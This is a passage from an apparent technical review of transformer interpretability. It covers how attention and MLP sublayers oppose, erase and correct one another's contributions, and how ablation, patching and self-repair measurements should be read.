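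The patching result of 0.10 is also not directly comparable with attention's −1.18, because the first is a change in probability averaged over all levels of plain probability, and the second is a logit score on the prompts where the word was most likely. Subtracting 1.18 from a token's logit lowers its probability from 0.50 to 0.24, but from 0.99 only to 0.97.

### Errors in the first version

These figures come from a revised version of the paper, for which Rana reran every experiment and listed the mistakes in the first version. None of the mistakes involved the arithmetic of splitting a logit into parts, and checking that the parts add up would have caught few of them.

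The logit lens mistakenly applied the final normalisation twice at the last layer, where the successes and failures differ most. The revised code checks that the lens reading at that layer equals the model's actual output. The patching code also reused a stored state that earlier patches had changed, so the measured effect of a layer could include changes left over from patches to other layers. The revised code runs each patch from scratch and checks that the output stays the same when nothing is replaced.

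The original confidence intervals treated the 40,000 sampled answers as independent, although each prompt had 16 answers. If all 16 answers to a prompt always agreed, the intervals would be four times too narrow. The measure of the word's probability also counted overlapping spellings more than once and capped the total at 1. The prompts lacked the chat format the model was trained on, batches of unequal-length prompts lacked the padding needed to align their ends, and a filter described in the paper was never applied.

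The most instructive mistake in the first version is that it classified failures without giving comparison rates for successes. One of its signatures of failure, more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not", occurs in 90 percent of failures but also in 93 percent of successes, so it does not distinguish the two. An increase in the word's probability after the instruction is a better sign, since it occurs in 27 percent of failures and 13 percent of successes.

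Some numerical noise remains. In bfloat16, processing the same prompt in different batches changed the probabilities by a median of 0.003, but by 0.18 in the worst of 250 cases. An average over 125 prompts should be fairly stable, but a change of 0.10 on a single prompt could be noise.

### Late MLPs that support the choice

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about concluding from one study that attention and late MLPs have fixed, opposing roles. To find which parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 determine whether it prefers a smaller, earlier reward or a larger, later one, the researchers patched activations between prompts that stated different time horizons.

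The components with the largest average effects were, in order, the attention sublayer of layer 24, the MLPs of layers 35 and 31, and the attention sublayer of layer 21. With a gradient-based method that needs less compute, the largest effects were also at layer 24, with a second peak in layers 31 to 35. The late MLPs thus rank alongside the main attention sublayers as contributors to the choice, and the ranking provides no evidence that they suppress what attention added.

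A late MLP could still suppress something, since a list of the strongest contributors is poorly suited to finding components that work against the choice. A late MLP may also have a large effect only because it passes on what attention in layer 24 wrote. Since the leading components are in different layers, the ranking doesn't test for opposition within one layer.

The roles also changed with the task. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues had the model classify a time horizon as short or long, the same attention sublayer in layer 24 again mattered, but the most important MLPs were mostly in layers 8 to 11.

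### Writing along a truth direction

Attention and the MLP can also oppose each other along a direction in the residual stream that doesn't correspond to any token. Vicidomini looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, using pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". He read the states at the full stop that ends each sentence, so the final token is identical within a pair. The truth direction is the one along which the paired states differ most.

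To score a sublayer, Vicidomini projects its output onto this direction, subtracts the average projection for false statements from the average for true ones, and divides by the spread of the projections. A positive score means the sublayer moves true statements towards the "true" side relative to false ones.

The layer where the MLP's contribution appeared to reverse generally moved with the layer where Vicidomini fitted the direction. In 13 of the 14 models, the MLP's score was positive in the layer where the direction separated the statements best, and negative in the next layer. In Qwen2.5-3B, it went from +0.68 to −1.25. The state after a layer includes that layer's MLP output, so a direction fitted to this state partly points along that output.

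Fitting the direction to the state just before the MLP removes this bias. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP's score in the layer used for fitting then falls from +0.69 to −1.16, while attention scores +1.38. However, the state before the MLP already includes that layer's attention output, so attention now has the same advantage that the MLP had before. The reference is therefore clean only for the MLP, although the paper describes the two as near mirror images under a clean reference.

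A fairer test scores each sublayer on directions fitted in earlier layers, before either sublayer has added its output. On this test, too, the MLP's scores were negative and attention's were positive nearly everywhere a direction could be found. The opposition therefore seems real, although attention's scores on directions fitted in its own layer are probably inflated.

Phi-2 helps to rule out the explanation that the MLP is responding to attention in its own layer, because its layers run the two in parallel. Vicidomini predicted that Phi-2 would not show the pattern, but it did. With the direction fitted to the incoming state plus the attention output, the MLP scored between −0.64 and −0.71 at three layers, and attention between +0.59 and +1.18. The MLP may still be responding to earlier layers, which the next section covers.

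The pattern was less regular in two Granite models, where the MLP is a mixture of experts. In this design, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. At the layer where truth was most readable, attention behaved as in the other models, but the MLP scored −0.58 in the smaller model and +0.47 in the larger. One possible reason is that the two sentences of a pair go to different experts, so their outputs aren't comparable. Nobody has checked how often this happens in these models.

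#### How much the opposition matters

Vicidomini measured readability as the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is chance). In a test on six models, removing the part of an MLP's output along the truth direction usually raised later readability, but only by 0.014 on average. Removing the part along a random direction had almost no effect.

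Setting the MLP outputs to zero in the three layers after the peak raised readability much more, by 0.05 to 0.21 across nine models. The truth direction was refitted after this change, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the 0.014. Still, they suggest that most of the loss of readability doesn't come from the MLP writing directly against the truth direction.

In three models, removing the part of the MLP's output at right angles to the truth direction lowered later readability by 0.02 to 0.03, so that part isn't just interference. It can't change the projection onto the truth direction at the layer where it is written, so later layers must be converting some of it into a signal along that direction.

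These tests show how easily an observer can separate true statements from false ones along a direction in the residual stream. None of them measured whether the model's answers became more or less true.

### Opposing neurons inside one MLP

An MLP's total score can also hide opposing contributions from its neurons. Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 18,944 MLP neurons, and the +9.66 in the forbidden-word study could, for example, be the sum of +30 from some and −20.34 from others.

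The weights fix the vector that a neuron writes, so the sign of its activation decides whether it promotes or suppresses a given token. In GPT-2, activations are almost never far below zero, so a neuron that promotes a token when it is strongly active does so in every text. In gated MLPs, such as Qwen's, the gate value is rarely far below zero, but it multiplies a second value that can have either sign, so the same neuron can promote a token in one text and suppress it in another.

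Suppose the vectors of two neurons have dot products of 0.5 and 0.4 with a token's output direction. Both neurons have a gate value of 2, and their second values are 3 and −3. They contribute +3 and −2.4 to the token's logit, a net of 0.6. If another text reverses the signs of the second values but leaves the gates unchanged, the contributions become −3 and +2.4. An analyst who looked only at which gates were open would see no difference between the texts.

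The truth experiments suggest that the second value matters more in practice than the gate value. In the three layers after the peak, Vicidomini replaced either the gate values or the second values with their average over each pair of sentences, so that they no longer differed between the true and the false sentence. The table gives the resulting increase in readability.

| Model | Gate values averaged | Second values averaged |
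|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.040 | +0.089 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.008 | +0.064 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.028 | +0.123 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.056 | +0.122 |
| OLMo-2-1B | +0.045 | +0.114 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.032 | +0.068 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | +0.113 | +0.103 |

In six of the seven models, averaging the second values helped at least twice as much as averaging the gates. In TinyLlama, the two helped about equally. This is evidence about how an MLP's output comes to oppose a direction, but it doesn't show how many neurons write for or against that direction, because each intervention changes all the neurons at once.

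Finding both neurons that promote a token and neurons that suppress it would not be surprising in itself. If their scores were independent and centred on zero, 18,944 neurons would have a cancellation ratio below 0.01. Showing that the opposition is organised would require a test on new prompts, like the one Wang ran on heads in Pythia.

### Cancellation that isn't about an answer

Some papers report that a layer's parts cancel each other in a quantity that is neither a token's score nor a vector. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) studied how MLPs (also called feed-forward networks) change the mixture of input tokens in each position's vector, using BERT, GPT-2 and similar models. An MLP processes one position at a time, but the vector it receives already mixes information from several tokens,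 and the MLP can amplify some of that information more than the rest.

To measure this, they split each position's vector into one part per input token and used the lengths of the parts as a map of which tokens contribute most. They compared the maps from before and after the MLP by rank correlation. The change, measured as one minus the correlation, averaged 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. Once they included the residual connection and the next normalisation, the map returned to nearly what it had been before the MLP.

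They gave two reasons why the residual connection and normalisation weaken the MLP's effect on the map. First, in most layers, the vector that bypasses the MLP is more than twice as long as the MLP's output, so adding it back makes the original mixture dominate again. Second, the MLP's changes to the map are concentrated in a few coordinates with extreme values, and the normalisation's learned gain tends to be small for those coordinates. Ignoring the 1 percent of coordinates with the smallest gains reduced the MLP's effect on the map from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2.

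Kobayashi and colleagues take this as a sign of redundancy, but the decomposition suggests a weaker reading for GPT-2. Adding a long vector reduces the MLP output's share of the total without removing any of it. The normalisation gain then shrinks certain coordinates only in the copy that the next attention sublayer reads, so later components can still read those coordinates from the stream at full size. In BERT, normalisation applies to the stream itself, so the reduction carries through to everything that follows.

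The changes in effective rank mentioned in the background section, where attention raised the rank and the MLP lowered it, are also of this kind. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Moshe Eliasof measures how similarly a prompt's token positions vary. At each layer, he subtracts the average state over positions, computes the covariance between every pair of positions, and takes the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. With p_i for each eigenvalue's share of their sum,

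effective rank = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i)

Two equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38. Eliasof measured the opposing changes in effective rank at the layers where it is lowest. At those layers, the ratio of covariance between answer options to covariance within an option moved in the opposite direction to the rank. It fell by 4 percent on average through attention and rose by 2.5 percent through the MLP.

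Such changes don't require vectors to cancel. Suppose a prompt's states vary along two perpendicular directions with variances of 4 and 1, which gives an effective rank of 1.65. If attention raises the smaller variance to 2, the rank rises to 1.89. If the MLP then raises the larger variance to 8, the rank falls back to 1.65, even though the two sublayers wrote in perpendicular directions and neither removed anything.

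The effective rank also can't show which answer a layer supports, because reversing the sign of every state would leave the covariance matrix unchanged but would flip the sign of a projection onto any token's output direction. The depth at which the opposition occurs is further evidence of this. In Qwen2.5-7B, Eliasof found the lowest effective rank about a tenth of the way through the network, while answers read from intermediate layers were most accurate about three quarters of the way through.

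## Components that remove what earlier ones wrote

Phi-2's MLPs can't respond to attention in their own layer, but like the components of any transformer, they can respond to what earlier layers wrote. Erasure happens when a later component reads an earlier contribution and writes roughly its negative to the residual stream. Both vectors remain as terms in the decomposition, so an analyst who scores them separately finds two large, opposing contributions, even though the second only removes the first.

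### Why a model might clear the stream

A sublayer can only add to the stream, so it can't overwrite a value directly. According to *Deep Delta Learning* (2026), it has to infer the current value and write the difference. If the stream holds 5 along some direction and the value should be 2, the sublayer has to write −3. The paper proposes an architecture with this subtraction built in, whereas an ordinary transformer would have to learn it. Each update reads the amount x already present along a direction and adds β(v − x), where the model predicts the target v and the gate β. When β is 1, the new amount is v, whatever was there before.

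Elhage and colleagues suggested that a model might learn to remove content no later component needs because doing so would free capacity in the residual stream. Everything that earlier layers pass to later ones has to fit through the stream. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model with four MLP neurons per stream dimension in each layer, the layers on each side together have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

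Superposition weakens this argument but doesn't refute it, because superposition works only while few features are active at once. Content that stays in the residual stream after its last use adds to the number of active features and interferes with reading the others.

Elhage and colleagues also saw hints of such "memory management" in trained weights. Some neurons had input and output weights that pointed in nearly opposite directions, so when active they would write roughly the negative of the direction they read. Some heads attended mainly to the current token and had large negative eigenvalues in W_O W_V, so they would write back the negative of part of what they read. These components might delete information in general or only under certain conditions, and the weights alone are not enough to tell which.

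Some content becomes redundant quickly. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) studied a small two-layer sorting model and subtracted the first attention output from the stream as soon as the first MLP had read it. The attention output held nothing relevant to the model's decisions that the MLP's output didn't already contain. Because the researchers removed the content themselves, the experiment shows only that a model could erase it without harming its decisions.

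### The projection ratio

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, measured how much of a contribution b is present in another vector a with the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = a · b / ‖b‖²

Suppose a head writes b = (2, 0) and the state afterwards is (2, 5). The ratio (state · b)/(b · b) is 4/4 = 1, so all of b is present. A later component then writes (−1.8, 1), whose ratio, calculated the same way, is −0.9. The new state is (0.2, 6), with a ratio of 0.1.

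The ratios add up as the vectors do (1 − 0.9 = 0.1), so one can divide the loss of b exactly among the components that caused it. Cosine similarities don't add up this way, and they also depend on what else the state contains. In the example, the cosine between b and the state is only 0.37 even before any component removes b.

A ratio near zero doesn't prove that the information is gone, because a later component may have copied it to another direction. The ratio can also be negative because a component writes against b for unrelated reasons. To establish erasure, a researcher has to change b and check whether the opposing output changes too.

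### One erased head in a four-layer model

Janiak and colleagues studied GELU-4L, a GPT-2-style model with four layers, eight heads per layer and a 512-dimensional stream. They looked in 300 samples of the training text for contributions that vanished from the stream. The clearest case was head 2 of layer 0 (L0H2, counting from zero).

When L0H2 writes, the median ratio of the stream to the head's output rises from about 0 to about 1. It stays there until the end of layer 1, then drops to 0.12 after the attention sublayer of layer 2. Six of that sublayer's eight heads consistently write in the direction opposite to L0H2's output. Their combined ratio has a median of −0.907, so they remove about 91 percent of what L0H2 wrote.

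The quartiles of the combined ratio are −1.128 and −0.700, so in a quarter of cases the six heads remove at least 113 percent and leave a remainder with the opposite sign. Some imprecision is expected because none of the six can read how much the others are removing. The original blog post version of *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* attributes most of the variation to the token's position in the text.

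To test whether the six heads respond to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the state that layer 2's heads use to compute their value vectors. The queries and keys still included it, so the attention weights didn't change. The ratio after layer 2's attention rose from 0.12 to 0.91. They estimate that about 85 percent of the erasure in that layer depends on reading L0H2's output through the values.

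#### What this does to direct scores

Direct logit attribution assumes that a contribution reaches the end of the network intact. To measure how much erasure violates this assumption, Janiak and colleagues took the model's two most likely next tokens at every position in 30 samples, about 30,000 cases in total. They measured the contributions of L0H2 and the six erasing heads to the logit difference between the two tokens, counting only the part of the erasing heads' output that came from reading L0H2.

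The two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.70. The slope was −0.61, so for each logit that L0H2 appears to add, the erasing heads remove 0.61 on average. Perfect erasure would give −1 for both. The slope's magnitude is below the 91 percent, probably because the heads remove some parts of the vector more than others, and a token's output direction may lie along a part that they mostly leave alone.

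The relationship is hard to see in a standard analysis, which uses the erasing heads' whole output. When the researchers measured it this way, the correlation was only −0.16, presumably because these heads also have other functions.

They then wrote prompts on which the scores are misleading. They chose four tokens whose output directions align with L0H2's output, and for each one wrote a text that the model would naturally complete with it. One prompt was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model ranks "bottom" first, 1.07 logits ahead of "top", and L0H2 has a substantial positive score for "bottom" over "top". This score might suggest that the head helps to contrast the two shelves.

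When the researchers replaced L0H2's input with unrelated texts of the same length, its score stayed about the same. The head pushes towards "bottom" just as strongly when its input has nothing to do with cupboards, so it can't be using the sentence to choose the word. The same replacement greatly changed the scores of four other heads that had scored highly on these prompts.

This test shows that L0H2's score is constant, which is a separate problem from erasure. A head could add the same amount to "bottom" on every text without any later head removing it. According to the blog post, L0H2 resembles heads that carry information about position. If so, subtracting its average output at each position would remove most of its score on these prompts, and an analyst could do this without knowing about the erasing heads. The projection ratios and the correlation are better evidence that L0H2's contribution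 doesn't reach the output.

The study covers one head in one small model. It doesn't determine what L0H2's output is for or whether later components use the freed space, so it doesn't test the capacity argument.

A model might also subtract from what an earlier component wrote to correct an estimate. In *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, Bhargav and Gu (2024) trained a three-layer transformer to continue sequences in which each vector is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a constant. Measured by direct scores, heads in the first layer push towards the correct next vector and heads in the third layer push away from it. The third layer's value and output matrices together map a vector to roughly its negative. Bhargav and Gu hypothesise that the first layer overestimates and the third subtracts the excess. In a table of direct scores, this kind of correction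 would look the same as clearing space.

### Early and late removal in larger models

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the cosine similarity between each sublayer's output and the residual stream it was added to, using Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems. They interpreted a negative cosine as erasing what was in the stream, a positive one as strengthening it, and zero as writing something new. The cosines were mostly positive in the early layers, then negative in most of the remaining layers of the first half. Around the middle of the network, they switched sharply to positive, and the sublayers' outputs became much smaller relative to the stream.

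Csordás and colleagues mention two limits of this reading. When features are in superposition, a negative cosine may not correspond to erasing any single feature, and if a layer erases some content while adding new content, the cosine won't reveal the addition. The comparison also uses the whole state, so it can't identify which earlier component's contribution a layer opposes.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates of the residual stream. One or two early layers write them, they persist through the middle layers, and one or a few late layers cancel them by writing values of matching size and opposite sign. These activations dominate the stream throughout the middle layers but are mostly gone by the time the model computes its logits.

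### Layers that partly reverse the one before

Patrawala and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025, revised September 2026) report that in many models removal happens much sooner, with each layer partly reversing what the previous layer wrote.

They recorded every layer's contribution on about 100,000 tokens of WikiText, computed the cosine similarity between each pair of layers at each token, and averaged the results. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, with some pairs as low as −0.4. The opposition was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. Layers further apart were on average roughly perpendicular or positively aligned.

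The distribution of cosines between adjacent layers has two peaks, a large one near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1, with a dip between them around −0.1. Patrawala and colleagues therefore count any cosine below −0.1 as a correction.

If the two layers' contributions have a cosine of −0.2 and are equally long, the projection ratio is also −0.2, so the second layer removes a net fifth of what the first one wrote. Only 4 percent of the squared length of the second layer's output lies along the first layer's contribution.

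It is still much more than chance would produce. The stricter of the two baselines in the background section pairs a layer's output on one token with the next layer's output on a different token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosines of these mismatched pairs averaged −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033, even though 500 to 800 of the 4096 dimensions account for 80 percent of the variance in the layers where correction is most active.

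If adjacent layers wrote fixed vectors that opposed each other on every text, the cosines for mismatched pairs of tokens would also be clearly negative. Their average is close to zero, so the opposition must depend mostly on the particular token.

#### When it appears

The pattern develops during pretraining. Patrawala and colleagues examined seven checkpoints from each of three OLMo models. After 5 percent of OLMo 7B's training, adjacent layers did not consistently oppose each other. By 21 percent, or about half a trillion tokens, opposition had appeared in the middle of the network, and it then strengthened and spread to more layers. Therefore, neither the architecture alone nor later fine-tuning produces the pattern.

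They also counted corrections per token in text written by Llama 3.1 8B, which has 31 pairs of adjacent layers. A newline averaged 12.4 corrections and the word "sustainability" 7.6. Numbers, dates and punctuation tended to have higher counts than ordinary words. In long WikiText documents, the average rose by about one correction for every thousand tokens of preceding text. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that tokens need more correction when their meaning depends more on context.

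Among the highest counts, "Jul", "Today" and "user" each occur exactly 100 times in 100 documents, with a standard error of zero. They presumably come from a fixed header, in which case each is effectively a single observation. The marker that begins every text has no corrections in Llama. Patrawala and colleagues attribute this to its lack of context, but the first token's state also often has an extremely large norm, which could be another reason it behaves differently.

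#### Which sublayers do it

Patrawala and colleagues also compared the sublayers separately. Attention outputs in different layers were positively correlated. Each MLP's output tended to oppose that of the previous layer's MLP. MLP outputs also opposed attention outputs from the same layer and the one before. Attention outputs opposed only the MLP outputs of earlier layers.

They conclude that MLPs do most of the correction. This agrees with Vicidomini's finding that MLPs write against the truth direction where attention writes along it, although Vicidomini's result concerns only that direction and theirs concerns whole vectors.

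### Whether the next layer responds

Adjacent layers read similar states, so a shared cause could make their outputs oppose each other even if neither affected the other. To rule this out, Patrawala and colleagues took one layer's contribution, a, and added αa to the next layer's input, with α ranging from −1, which removes the contribution, to 1, which doubles it. They then measured the cosine between a and the next layer's new output.

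The cosine fell almost linearly as α rose, so the next layer responds to the contribution. The response began to weaken when α exceeded 2, which makes the contribution more than three times its normal strength.

At α = −1, which removes the contribution, the cosine became positive, most strongly in early layers. This means the next layer wrote part of the missing contribution. This resembles self-repair, which the next section covers, but Patrawala and colleagues caution that such states don't occur in normal use.

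The positive cosine also suggests that the next layer may be adjusting an amount towards a target. Suppose the target along some direction is 0.6 and the next layer closes half the gap. If the previous layer writes 1, the next layer writes 0.5 × (0.6 − 1) = −0.2. Doubling the previous layer's contribution makes the next layer write −0.7, and removing it makes the next layer write +0.3. These signs match the experiment, although the example includes no step that tests whether the earlier content is wrong.

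A layer receives only the sum of everything written so far, so it is also unclear how it could single out the previous layer's contribution. Patrawala and colleagues raise this difficulty and suggest that the layer targets certain kinds of content instead. Scaling an older layer's contribution in the same way would show whether the response is specific to the previous layer's.

#### Which directions it corrects

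They used the Jacobian to find out whether the next layer shrinks the whole contribution or only parts of it. The Jacobian is a matrix J that describes how a layer's output changes when its input changes slightly. If b is the layer's normal output and Δ is a small change in its input, the new output is approximately b + JΔ.

The layer works against the change if the dot product of Δ and JΔ is negative. This dot product stays the same if J is replaced by its symmetric part, J̄ = ½(J + Jᵀ), whose eigenvectors are perpendicular to one another. With λₙ for the eigenvalues and qₙ for the projection of Δ on each eigenvector,

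Δ · JΔ = Σₙ λₙ qₙ²

An eigenvalue of −1 means that the layer fully cancels a small change along that eigenvector. An eigenvalue of 0 leaves the change as it is, and +0.5 increases it by half. For example, if Δ has projections of 2 and 1 on directions with eigenvalues −1 and +0.5, the sum of the eigenvalues weighted by the squared projections is −4 + 0.5 = −3.5, so the layer opposes the change overall but reinforces the part along the second direction.

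Patrawala and colleagues examined the fifty eigenvectors along which the previous layer had written most, for 50 cases with a correction and 50 without. The eigenvalues clustered near −1 and +0.5 in the cases with a correction and had a single peak at 0 in the others. So when the next layer makes a correction, it reverses some directions and strengthens others rather than scaling down the whole contribution.

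Patrawala and colleagues described the corrected subspace as small in their NeurIPS abstract. In the revised paper, they instead describe the reinforced subspace as the smaller of the two, and report that about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues are negative.

The fifty directions account for only a little over 15 percent of the previous layer's contribution, measured by squared length. The approximation was accurate to about 5 percent when the contribution changed by less than a tenth, so it describes small changes, not the removal of the whole vector. Some of the contribution can also remain along a direction with an eigenvalue of −1. A layer that always set the amount along that direction to 0.6 would have this eigenvalue because it would cancel any extra amount, but it would still leave 0.6.

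Taking the symmetric part of J also hides whether the layer deletes content or moves it. Suppose J has rows (−1, −2) and (2, 0). If the input changes by (1, 0), the layer's output changes by (−1, 2), so the stream after the layer changes by (0, 2). The content has moved to the second axis, where later components could still read it. The symmetric part, however, has an eigenvalue of −1 along the first axis, which suggests that the layer deletes the content.

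### Propose and reject

Patrawala and colleagues explain these results with the "propose-and-reject" hypothesis, in which a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer uses context to remove the ones that don't fit. In their example, the token "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next would remove the ones that were wrong for that number.

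They say that they don't test this. The hypothesis fits the selective correction and the higher counts in longer contexts, but both might also come from a layer that adjusts amounts towards targets. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to identify the features that the next layer removes and check whether they are wrong for the text more often than the features it keeps.

The residual stream's limited capacity does not explain such quick removal well. Content could stay in the stream until several layers had used it, but here only the next layer can read it before part of it is removed.

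Another possible cause is normalisation, which removes information about the stream's length from the input to most sublayers. Their outputs might be large enough for a long stream and therefore too large for a short one, and the next layer would then correct the excess. Patrawala and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because the correction is selective and also appears in OLMo 2, whose sublayers read the stream without normalising it first.

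It is also unknown whether correction is an efficient way to compute or an inefficiency that the architecture imposes. Patrawala and colleagues suggest modifying the architecture to reduce correction. If the modified model reached a lower loss, that would point to an inefficiency. The update in *Deep Delta Learning*, which has revision built in, seems a natural candidate for such an experiment.

### Why GPT-2 and Phi lack the pattern

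Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may explain why GPT-2 and the Phi models show no adjacent-layer correction. GPT-2 applies dropout to the outputs of its attention and MLP sublayers, and so does Phi-3, although Phi-3 is otherwise based on Llama 2. This explanation is plausible because dropout makes precise cancellation unreliable during training. If one layer writes +1 and the next writes −1 to cancel it, dropout will sometimes delete the −1 and leave the full +1.

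But the only evidence is that two families with dropout lack the pattern, and they may differ from the other five in other ways, such as their training data. Training the same model with and without dropout would test this directly.

Even without the pattern, components in these models can still work against earlier ones. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 suppresses tokens that earlier layers have predicted, and in Phi-2, an earlier Phi model, MLPs write against the truth direction. An average cosine between whole layers can easily miss opposition that involves one head or one direction. It could also miss the erasure of L0H2's output, which involves a single writing head and happens two layers later.

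### What a reading at one layer can't show

Suppose layer 10 writes +2 along each of two directions, and layer 11 removes one of them.

| | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 writes | +2 | +2 |
| State after layer 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Layer 11 writes | −2 | 0 |
| State after layer 11 | 0 | 2 |

In the state after layer 10, A and B look equally important. That state doesn't show whether layer 11 will remove A, because this also depends on layer 11's weights and the context it reads. A probe or sparse autoencoder applied at this point would detect both A and B, a problem discussed in the section on features.

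Reading layer 11's output alone is misleading in the opposite way, because its −2 looks like evidence against A when the layer may only be removing information that is no longer needed. If A is a token's output direction, the two layers have direct scores of +2 and −2, and their cancellation ratio is 0, the same as for two heads that promote competing answers. A low ratio across layers can therefore come from temporary storage as well as conflicting evidence.

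Following the projection ratio through later layers shows which contributions last, and it needs only the states and outputs that a decomposition already records. But a contribution that doesn't last may still have affected the answer. If a head in layer 11 reads A before the MLP removes it, and uses it to raise the logit of the correct answer, the answer depends on A even though none of A remains in the final state.

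## Testing attributions by ablation and patching

Direct scores leave out how later components' outputs would change if one component's contribution were missing. To include those changes, researchers replace the component's output and rerun the rest of the model. The result depends on the replacement and on which later components they allow to change.

### What each intervention tests

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. It tests the effect of everything the component writes, including any part that is the same for every text. Many components never write anything close to zero, so later layers may receive a state unlike any in training.

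Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many texts, so it tests only the part of that output that varies from text to text. If a canceller lowers a logit by 2.4 on every text, mean ablation leaves the logit unchanged, because the canceller's average output equals its actual output, while zero ablation raises the logit by 2.4.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another, randomly chosen text. The component produces such vectors in normal use, but they carry content from the other text, so results vary with the text chosen. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) therefore used replacements from 15 other prompts.

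Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it produces on a matched prompt that differs in a controlled way, such as a different name. It tests which components carry the difference between the two prompts, so a component that writes the same vector on both has zero measured effect, however important it is. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, insert activations from the altered prompt into the run on the original one, but many researchers do the reverse. The two directions can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, replacing the activation of only one in the original run changes nothing, while restoring either one in the altered run brings the answer back.

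Path patching replaces a component's output only where certain later components read it. It tests whether one component affects the output through another.

McGrath and colleagues express these differences as total, direct and indirect effects. The total effect of changing a component's output includes the responses of all later components. The direct effect is the effect when all other components are held at their original outputs. The indirect effect is the effect when the component is left unchanged but later components are given the outputs they would have had after the change. If the experimenter also fixes the final normalisation, the direct effect of zero ablation is the direct logit attribution score with its sign reversed.

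### A canceller that reacts and one that doesn't

Suppose a writer adds 3 to a logit. A canceller in a later layer reads this contribution and writes −0.8 times as much, which is −2.4, leaving a net contribution of 0.6. A second model has the same writer, but its canceller writes −2.4 regardless of what it reads. If we ignore normalisation, direct logit attribution assigns +3 to the writer and −2.4 to the canceller in both models. Interventions change the logit by the following amounts.

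| Intervention | Reactive canceller | Fixed canceller |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the writer | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| Remove the canceller | +2.4 | +2.4 |
| Remove both | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Sum of the two single removals | +1.8 | −0.6 |
| Remove the writer from the canceller's input only | +2.4 | 0 |
| Remove the writer but hold the canceller at −2.4 | −3.0 | −3.0 |

In the model with the reactive canceller, removing the writer causes a drop of only 0.6, because the canceller then has nothing to cancel. Someone relying on ablation alone would conclude that the canceller has four times as much influence as the writer. In the other model, the canceller still subtracts 2.4 after the writer is removed, so the drop is the full 3.

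With the fixed canceller, the effects of removing each part alone add up to the effect of removing both. With the reactive canceller, the sum differs from the joint effect by 2.4, the amount by which the canceller's output shrinks when the writer is removed. Effects that add up are therefore evidence that the two parts don't react to each other.

Additive effects don't prove that two components act independently, because most studies report averages. When the component that writes a signal is ablated, the component that cancels it might weaken on half the prompts and strengthen by the same amount on the other half, and the average effects would still add up.

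Non-additive effects don't prove that one part reacts to the other either. If the logit in the example is the margin between two possible answers, one can restate the fixed canceller's effects as probabilities. The answer's probability starts at 65 percent. Removing the writer lowers it by 56 percentage points, removing the canceller raises it by 31, and removing both lowers it by 15. The two individual effects sum to about −26 points rather than −15 because probability is not linear in the margin, even though neither part reacts to the other.

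The effects of removing the writers and cancellers that Wang identified in Pythia were additive to within 0.09 nats, so most of their opposition is probably fixed. If the cancellers had responded only to those writers, removing both groups would have had the same effect as removing the writers alone. In the 410M model on the hierarchical task, removing both had an effect of 0.00, and removing the writers alone had an effect of −0.25. The cancellers could still be responding to components outside the writer group.

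### Self-repair

Self-repair means that later components change their output in a way that makes up for an ablated one. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the ablated component's direct score

For the reactive canceller, this is −0.6 − (−3) = 2.4, or four fifths of the loss. The 2.4 arises because the canceller stops subtracting, so the model seems to repair the loss even though no component has replaced the writer's contribution.

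McGrath and colleagues measured self-repair in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they computed every sublayer's direct score for the model's top token. They then resample-ablated one sublayer, ran the model again and recomputed the direct scores of all later sublayers.

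For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than the direct score suggests, even though it removes the direct contribution and may also remove input that later layers use. In the paper's examples, ablating one attention layer caused a later attention layer to promote the answer more strongly, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Many late MLPs had been suppressing the top token, and they suppressed it less after the ablation.

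After ablation of a middle layer, replacement by other attention layers and reduced opposition from MLPs together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The ablated layer's direct effect predicted this response best at layer 23, where it accounted for 92 percent of the variance. Almost all of the response at that layer came from the MLPs, so most of the apparent repair there was MLPs cancelling less because there was less to cancel. Replacement by other attention layers mattered more at earlier layers.

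An earlier study had suggested that dropout leads models to learn backups, but that cannot explain this result because DeepMind trained the model without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would make backups useful.

#### Single heads and the part due to normalisation

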